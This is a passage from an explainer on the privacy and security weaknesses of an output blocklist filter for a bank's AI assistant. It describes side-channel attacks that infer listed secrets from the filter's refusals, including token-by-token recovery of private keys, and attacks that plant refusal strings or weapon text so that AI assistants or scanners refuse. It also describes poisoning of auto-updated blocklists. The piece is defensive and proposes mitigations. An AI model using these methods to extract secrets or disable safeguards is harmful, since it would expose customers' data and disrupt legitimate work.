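A common suggestion is to add a salt, which is random text combined with each value before hashing. A salt prevents an attacker from using a table of hashes computed in advance. But companies usually store the salt next to the hashes, so an attacker can steal both and use the salt to hash guesses. A reader named Dan Kaminsky made this objection under Felten's post, and Felten agreed that the company needs a secret and has to protect it. In practice, the secret is a long random key used with a hash function designed for one, such as HMAC, so an attacker without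 the key can't compute the hash of any guess.

But the filter needs the key to check responses, so an attacker who takes over the filter's server may get the key too. The bank can keep the key in a separate service that returns hashes but never the key. An intruder could still have that service hash guesses, but the service can limit how fast it does so. At ten hashes a second, trying all 100 million account numbers would take 116 days.

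Even with a key, equal numbers give equal hashes, so if the bank uses one key for two tables, an employee can link a customer's records across them without knowing the number.

### Vendors and legal duties

If a vendor runs the blocklist check, either the vendor sees the bank's responses or the bank gets a copy of the vendor's list. *Half-Moon Cookie* (Zhang, Chakraborti and Reiter, 2026) describes a cryptographic check for malware that avoids both. It reveals nothing about the file's contents to the server, and reveals to the client only whether the file resembles something on the server's blocklist. The full check is slow, so the sender of a file runs it in advance, and each recipient runs a much faster check to confirm that the file passed. This would save little time for a chat assistant, because every reply is new and needs the full check. The bank would do better to run the filter on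 its own servers.

Hashing the list doesn't release the bank from its legal duties either. In 2024 guidance, FTC staff told companies not to "act or claim as if hashing personal information renders it anonymized". They cited a complaint alleging that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, sent Facebook hashed email addresses knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing.

The EU's GDPR, whose main principles also apply in Britain, sets broader duties. Article 5 requires companies to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose, delete it when they no longer need it, and keep it secure. For the blocklist, this means uploading only the account numbers from each customer's record and letting few employees read them. When a customer leaves, the bank should delete the entry once the number is gone from everything the assistant can read. If it deletes the entry earlier, the assistant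 could still leak the number from an old email. Article 15 gives people a right to see the data a company holds about them, which can include logged replies.

### Inference from what the filter lets through

An attacker may not need to steal the list, because the filter uses the right key to test every number the model writes. Deep and colleagues count it as a strength that the same response always gets the same decision, but this also means an attacker can learn something about the list from each decision.

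Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023) explain in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* that if a filter never lets a listed text through, any text that appears is not on the list, whereas a refusal is weaker evidence because the model may have refused for some other reason. Suppose 1% of the numbers an attacker tries are on the list, and the model refuses one request in five at random. The chance that a number is on the list is then about 5% after one refusal and 86% after four refusals of the same request.

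Debenedetti and colleagues applied this logic to GitHub's Copilot, whose filter blocked code from its training data. They tested code that programmers had added to a popular project at different times. With the filter on, Copilot could reproduce all the tested code added after October 2021, so GitHub probably last collected the data then. The results for older code were less clear, apparently because the filter also blocked near matches.

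### The test with 1,000 private keys

The same researchers then simulated a more serious attack. They built a Bloom filter from every 20-token sequence in the training text of GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, and added 1,000 private keys of a kind used to log in to servers. The models had never seen these keys, so only the filter could reveal them. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using roughly 340,000 queries per key. The success rate was almost the same for all three models, although the largest had over 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

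The attack worked because the filter stored each private key as overlapping pieces, which let the attacker confirm one token before guessing the next. Guessing a whole key at once would have been infeasible, but guessing by token means the possibilities for each token are added instead of multiplied. An eight-digit number would take at most 80 guesses one digit at a time, compared with up to 100 million if the filter reacted only to the complete number.

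The table compares the conditions of the test with those for a list of account numbers.

| Condition in the test | Does it hold for account numbers? |
|---|---|
| The filter confirms part of a secret | No, if it acts only on complete numbers |
| The attacker knows how the secret begins | Sometimes the attacker knows a few digits |
| The model will write text the attacker proposes | Usually |
| The attacker can send hundreds of thousands of queries | Only if the bank sets no effective limit |

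Long documents that the bank stores as n-grams meet the first condition, so the attack works much better on them. Account numbers can also meet it if the application streams its replies. If the filter holds back digits only while they match the start of an entry, the delay reveals whether any entry starts with those digits. The bank can prevent this by holding back every number until it is complete.

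*Plaintext Recovery Against Post-Filtering Access Control* (2026) describes databases whose response times reveal partial information about a hidden value, which lets an attacker find it by repeatedly halving the range of possibilities. A nine-digit number takes about 30 correct answers. Errors accumulate, so if each answer is 99% reliable, the whole search succeeds only about 74% of the time.

Even without partial answers, an attacker can learn something from a list of complete numbers. Suppose a receipt shows the last four digits of Priya's account number. That leaves 10,000 possibilities, of which about 100 are real accounts. The filter would block all of those, so the attacker couldn't tell which one is hers. The bank could reduce false alarms by blocking a number only when the right surname appears nearby, but this added precision would also make each block more revealing. If one customer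 in a thousand has Priya's surname, there is only about a 10% chance that any of the other 99 or so accounts also fits, so a number blocked alongside her surname is probably hers.

An attacker may need only one guess to find out whether a name is on the list. If a clinic puts its patients' names on a blocklist, a blocked reply about someone suggests that the person is a patient.

A model's own refusals can leak information in a similar way. Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026), in *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, found that two of three models refused more often to repeat a list of strings when the list contained a fragment of their secret.

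### Making a block less informative

**Query limits** would have slowed the attack on the private keys. At 1,000 queries a day, recovering one key would take 340 days from one account, but less than four days from a hundred accounts. The limit should count every number the filter checks, not just blocked replies. One message can contain many guesses, and in a search through 10,000 candidates, perhaps only the right one triggers a block, so a rule that ends the session after three blocks would never apply. Cost is also unlikely to stop an attacker. In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues (2025) imitated the general policies of three commercial systems' filters for less than $85 in queries, though they didn't try to recover list entries.

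To catch a search spread over many accounts, the bank might compare queries from all its users, but this can create another leak. Debenedetti and colleagues tested an image classifier's defence that rejected any query similar to an earlier one from any user. They submitted 2,000 images and identified, without error, the 1,000 that other users had already sent. Counting total checks across accounts is safer than rejecting a query because it resembles another user's.

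If every block returns the same message, an attacker can't tell from it whether the blocklist, the input filter or a topic rule caused the block. The attacker can still see that something was blocked, and can repeat the request to rule out a chance refusal. The delay before the message should also be the same, because a difference may reveal which check stopped the reply.

*PromptKeeper* (Jiang, Jin and He, 2024) hides the fact that a response was blocked. When the system detects that a response leaks the system prompt, it generates another using a harmless dummy prompt. In one demonstration, the secret was a 100-word limit on emails, and the attacker asked the model to repeat a sentence containing a guess at the limit. A version that returned nothing after detecting a leak revealed the limit, because it returned nothing only when the guess was close to 100. The version with the dummy prompt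 repeated the sentence every time. The researchers tested PromptKeeper only on models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

The bank could do something similar by letting the assistant repeat any account number the user has just typed, whether or not it is on the list. The user learns nothing new from the repetition, but the filter would need another way to catch a reply that adds the account holder's name or balance. The exception also fails if the attacker gets the model to assemble the number from pieces, because the complete number never appears in the user's message.

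Fuzzy matching makes it harder to tell exactly which text is on the list, but it is impractical for a large set of numbers. If a filter for eight-digit account numbers also blocked every number that differs from an entry by one digit, each entry would cover 73 numbers, and a million entries would block about half of all eight-digit numbers. For a single secret, fuzzy matching may help the attacker, since a blocked near miss shows that the guess is close, as it did with the word limit.

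**Leaving rare secrets off the list** is the simplest protection. If the assistant has no access to a private key, it can't leak the key, so listing it only creates a risk. A pattern that matches the standard private-key header can block such keys without storing them.

### Documents that provoke a refusal

An attacker can also use the filter to stop the assistant from doing its work by planting listed text in a document. The attacker needs to know some text that the filter blocks, but this is often easy to find. Scammers know the web addresses they used in earlier scams, and any valid card number matches a card-number pattern.

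Suppose the bank uses an assistant to screen invoices for fraud, and a forged invoice contains a web address on the blocklist. The assistant quotes the address in its warning, so the filter blocks the warning. If the payment system treats the absence of a warning as approval, the bank pays the invoice.

The closest documented case involves a test string that Anthropic published so developers could check how their software handled refusals. In *Claude Magic String Denial of Service*, Frichette explains how anyone could use the string to make Claude refuse. *403 blocking claude* reports tests in which Claude ended conversations after reading web pages that contained it.

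*The Refusal String Attack* (2026), a post on an AI agent's own blog, reports that somebody put the refusal string on the agent's Wikipedia talk page. Every scheduled run that fetched the page then stopped without an error message, and finding the cause took twelve hours. Anthropic had patched the behaviour by May 2026.

That string worked as soon as Claude read it, but an output blocklist triggers only if the assistant repeats the listed text. A summary might omit the text, so planting a blocklist entry in a document would probably be less reliable, unless the document also contained an injected instruction to quote it.

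Malware authors have tried to provoke refusals without knowing any special string. Ferreira's *Hades malware campaign tricks AI scanners with fake nuclear weapon prompts* (2026) reports on malware containing text about weapons, meant to make an AI scanner refuse before it reaches the harmful code. ESET's *GuardBreaker* describes a similar trick using a code comment. These attacks target a model's safety training or safety filters, not a list of known texts. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) notes that public reports name no model or product that GuardBreaker got past.

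BugsToday advises companies to escalate a file when the scanner refuses to process it, and never to treat the refusal as a clean result. The bank should do the same with a blocked fraud report. But an attacker could then waste reviewers' time by planting documents that trigger the block. At two minutes each, 500 of them would take almost 17 hours to review. Redacting only the listed address would let the rest of the warning through and avoid most of this work.

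An attacker with access to a user's software can cause more lasting disruption. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* (2024) studies attacks that make a safeguard flag harmless requests as dangerous. *A Survey of Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which the attacker adds text to the template the user's software uses for every prompt, so the safeguard blocks most of what the user sends. The user can find and remove the text in the software's configuration files, but may not think to look there.

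### False examples in an automatically updated list

If a program adds entries without human approval, an attacker may be able to choose what the filter blocks. Harmless text can get onto such a list even without an attacker, as the blocked request for a Rome itinerary showed.

An attacker could get the bank's assistant to write dozens of scam-like replies that all include the bank's real helpline number. A program that looks for text shared by the flagged replies might then add that number to the blocklist. If 2% of the assistant's million replies quote the helpline number, the new entry would block 20,000 replies.

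Chung and Mok described this kind of attack in 2006 for systems that automatically wrote signatures of malicious network traffic. They called it an "allergy attack" because the system reacts to something harmless. *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword* describes a related attack on trained safeguards, in which the attacker poisons the fine-tuning data so that the safeguard blocks legitimate requests.

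Testing each new entry on harmless replies, as Peng and colleagues did with their patterns, would catch the helpline number because it is common. The test works less well for rare text. If a small charity's web address appears in one reply in 100,000, a sample of 30,000 harmless replies has a 74% chance of not containing it. An attacker could therefore get the charity's address onto the list, and the bank might not notice for months.

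The bank can keep a list of its own addresses and phone numbers that no blocklist entry may match. For other text, the program could require evidence from several unrelated customers before adding an entry, though an attacker may control more than one account. Human approval protects better, but it gives a real scam time to spread. As a compromise, the program could immediately send replies that match a new entry for review, and block them automatically only after somebody has approved the entry.
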